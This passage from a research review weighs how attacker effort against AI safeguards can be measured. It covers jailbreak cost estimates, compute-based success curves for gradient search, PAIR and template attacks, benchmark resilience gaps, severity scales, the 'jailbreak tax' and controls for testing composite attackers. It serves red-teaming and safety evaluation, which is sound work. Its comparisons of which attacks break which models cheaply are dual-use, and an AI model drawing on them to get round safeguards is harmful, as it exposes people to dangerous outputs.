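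This correction is questionable because the estimate assumes an attacker who tries candidates in random order and stops at the first success. If 63 candidates in 1,000 work, the attacker needs the same number of tries on average whether they are 63 different ideas or 63 versions of one. Duplicates do make the 6.3% a less certain guide to the success rate in a new pool of candidates. And if all 63 jailbreaks rely on one idea, a provider who blocks that idea may remove them all at once. A tester could report the uncorrected estimate of attacker effort and the number of distinct weaknesses separately.

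Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions to see how much the estimates depended on them. With different screening rules, the median cost across domains ranged from $120 to $323 for Grok 4.5 and from $285 to $979 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Costs rose roughly in proportion to the number of requests in the confirmation test. Requiring a higher success rate lowered the estimated cost, partly because the confirmation test then needs fewer requests. None of these changes altered the models' ranking by estimated cost.

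The $14,200 floor is less reliable than that order. Timm and colleagues give the same floor for Grok 4.5 in biology, but 63 jailbreaks at $58 each put the cost of the whole random search against Grok at only about $3,700. A third of that is about $1,200, and biology was one of five domains. The floor is also nearly the same for an attacker who screens candidates on eight requests as for one who tests every candidate on all 103, although the second does far more work, so it may be too high for an attacker who screens. The study's headline comparison, that some models cost over a hundred times as much to break as others, depends on this floor.

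Judge errors make the zeros in biology harder to interpret. On the replies that people labelled, the automatic judge missed a third of the real biology jailbreaks. If it missed the same share for every attack, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. It can't have missed that share for every attack, because the expert pool had ten universal biology jailbreaks against Grok 4.3. Still, some of the candidates scored as failing in biology may have been universal.

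All these prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, as Timm and colleagues point out, and exclude the labour of building them. They also cover only static attacks, so the universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported in GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't contradict the floor.

### Effort measured in computation

Prices change and differ between providers, so Ehghaghi and colleagues measure effort as the number of arithmetic operations an attack uses. Their risk-compute curve plots, for each limit on queries, the share of requests broken against the average computation spent per request. They summarise the curve by the computation at which an attack first breaks half the requests and by the average risk gained per unit of computation.

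The tests covered ten open models with up to 8 billion parameters and used three attacks: a gradient search that requires the target's weights, PAIR, and fixed templates tried at random. The table gives the computation, in trillions of operations, needed to succeed on half the requests, followed by the share of requests on which the attack succeeded within ten queries.

| Target | Gradient search | PAIR | Templates |
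|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 (99%) | 16 (99%) | 8 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 400 (73%) | 39 (97%) | 23 (94%) |
| Qwen3-4B | Never (36%) | 31 (98%) | 21 (86%) |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 189 (67%) | 45 (75%) | 25 (83%) |

PAIR and the templates have nearly the same success rate against the 7-billion-parameter model, but PAIR takes about 70% more computation to succeed on half the requests. The gradient search takes about 18 times as much computation as the templates and ends up succeeding on fewer requests.

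Breaking the larger Qwen2.5 model by gradient search takes 20 times as much computation as breaking the smaller one, mostly because the larger model is about 15 times the size and each pass through it takes about 15 times as much computation. The fall in the attack's success rate from 99% on the smaller model to 73% on the larger one is better evidence that the larger model resists this attack. Someone attacking a commercial model would pay the provider's prices rather than paying for the target's computation directly.

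The extra safety training made the Qwen3 model harder to break with PAIR and slightly harder with templates, but much easier with the gradient search. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this is because the training used attacks written in ordinary language, which are unlike the strings that gradient searches produce. Even with PAIR, the original model resists better when the attacker uses little computation, and the safety-trained model does better only when the attacker uses more, so a test at a single level of computation could have favoured either model.

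Later training can also undo earlier gains. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3, a model whose developers released a version after each stage of training. Within ten queries, templates succeeded on 50% of requests after the first stage, 67% after the second and 90% after the third. An evaluator who tested an early version would have overestimated the safety of the final one. Effort also varied within the safety-trained Qwen3 model, where the best-protected category of harm took about five times as much computation to break as the worst-protected one.

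The study stops at ten queries and uses small models and one automatic judge, so its numbers are weak evidence about current commercial systems. The curves are more useful, and a tester could plot them in dollars or calls instead.

### What current benchmarks and ratings leave out

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, from an industry consortium, measures how much a model's safety declines under attack. Testers send each harmful prompt unchanged, then again with each of a set of known jailbreaks applied. The resilience gap is the share of safe replies without jailbreaks minus the share with them. Across eight open-weight models, unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, an average gap of 7.57 percentage points. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points.

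The plain prompts provide a baseline that many jailbreak studies lack. The scoring also separates two kinds of harm, treating the act as acceptable and giving usable help. A reply that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it still counts as enabling it.

But the gap averages over eleven attacks, and an attacker would choose the best one. Suppose a model gives unsafe replies to 10% of plain prompts, ten attacks never work on it, and the eleventh works 90% of the time. The average rate of unsafe replies under attack is 8.2%, so the gap is negative and the model appears safer when attacked. Three of the five larger models did have negative gaps. The benchmark paper lists several possible reasons, including real robustness and models that fail to understand the altered prompts. Without results for each attack on each model, though, readers can't rule out a single strong attack. The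 benchmark also covers only single prompts that don't depend on earlier replies, so it can't show how success grows with effort.

Severity ratings apply to jailbreaks that someone has already found. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system modeled on CVSS, which scores software vulnerabilities. According to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026), it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment.

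A draft scale from Anthropic similarly scores a cybersecurity jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can obtain it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, each meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

This scale can underrate the risk from composite attackers. A technique that adds nothing to what an attacker can already do gets level 0 with no further scoring, but two such techniques could be dangerous together. Anthropic lets reviewers raise the level when a jailbreak links with other known findings, but someone has to test the combination first. A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to find also gets no points for ease of access. If an automated search can rediscover it for a few hundred dollars, keeping it secret offers much less protection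 than that score implies.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that AI companies dispute the severity of reported jailbreaks and decide alone when to fix them. A published curve of attacker effort would give both the companies and the people who report jailbreaks a measurement they could check.

Human effort is harder to measure. In a Gray Swan contest in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded 157,308 times, or about once in 36 attempts. Nearly three quarters of them never succeeded, so the average describes neither a typical participant nor an expert. Hours of work would be a more natural unit, provided the count includes people who failed. If ten testers work 40 hours each and two find a jailbreak, the effort is 200 hours per jailbreak, though counting only the two successful testers would give 40.

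Attacker effort alone is not enough to judge a safeguard, because a model that refuses everything is very hard to break. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that rewards models for refusing harmful requests, including under common adversarial techniques, while still answering harmless ones. A curve of attacker effort should likewise come with a measure of how often the safeguard blocks honest users.

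### Do jailbroken answers stay useful?

The disguise that gets a request past a safeguard can also make the model's answer worse. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax. If each attempt takes effort c and succeeds with probability p, and a successful answer is useful with probability u, the expected effort per useful answer is c/(pu).

Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic measured the tax in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), using 28 jailbreaks and five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal performance. Claude Opus 4.6, with its longest thinking time, lost 7.7%. If performance on these questions is a fair measure of usefulness, the tax raises the attacker's effort by about 49% for the small model and 8% for the large one. Both increases are small compared with the differences between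 safeguards.

The ability to read coded text explains much of the difference. Nineteen of the jailbreaks disguised the question with a cipher, and Opus 4.5 could decode some ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best one for each combination of jailbreak and question set. A determined attacker would do the same, but this slightly overstates how well the jailbroken models perform.

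The tax was higher for harder work. Across all models, performance fell by 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and by 12.0% on those that mostly needed recall. In a preliminary test of a longer agentic task, the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals fell by 40%. Jailbreaks that added more text also tended to reduce performance more. Attackers therefore have a reason to limit how many techniques they stack, although the tax shrinks as models improve. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not count on the tax when they argue that a model is safe.

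### Testing whether the combination matters

To find out why a composite attacker succeeds, the tester has to compare it with weaker versions at an equal budget, because even a complete curve of attack success against attacker effort doesn't show the reason.

| Control | What a clear lead for the full attack would show |
|---|---|
| The best generator alone, with the whole budget | The combination adds something beyond extra tries |
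| The same generators, without seeing replies or scores | Feedback helps |
| The same search, with the judge's scores shuffled among candidates | The scores carry useful information |
| The same generators taking turns, without sharing results | Building on each other's progress helps |
| The same techniques in separate prompts | Putting them in one prompt helps |

Suppose the full attack breaks 60% of requests, the generators taking turns break 50%, and the best generator alone breaks 35%. Of the full attack's 25-point gain over the best generator, 15 points come from using different generators and 10 from letting them share. If shuffling the judge's scores only lowers the full attack's success rate to 58%, those scores contribute very little to the search, and a cheaper judge would probably work as well.

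With 100 requests, the ten-point difference attributed to sharing could easily be chance. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about seven points. With 400 requests, it would be about 3.5 points, and a ten-point difference would be hard to explain by chance. Using the same requests for both versions usually makes the comparison more precise.

The tester should also compare the versions at several budgets. A composite that leads after 20 calls may only be finding the easy successes sooner, and the best generator alone may catch up by 1,000 calls. If the lead grows with the budget, more tries with that generator are a poor substitute for the combination. A tester who can run only one control should run the best generator alone, because that result is needed to show whether the combination adds anything.
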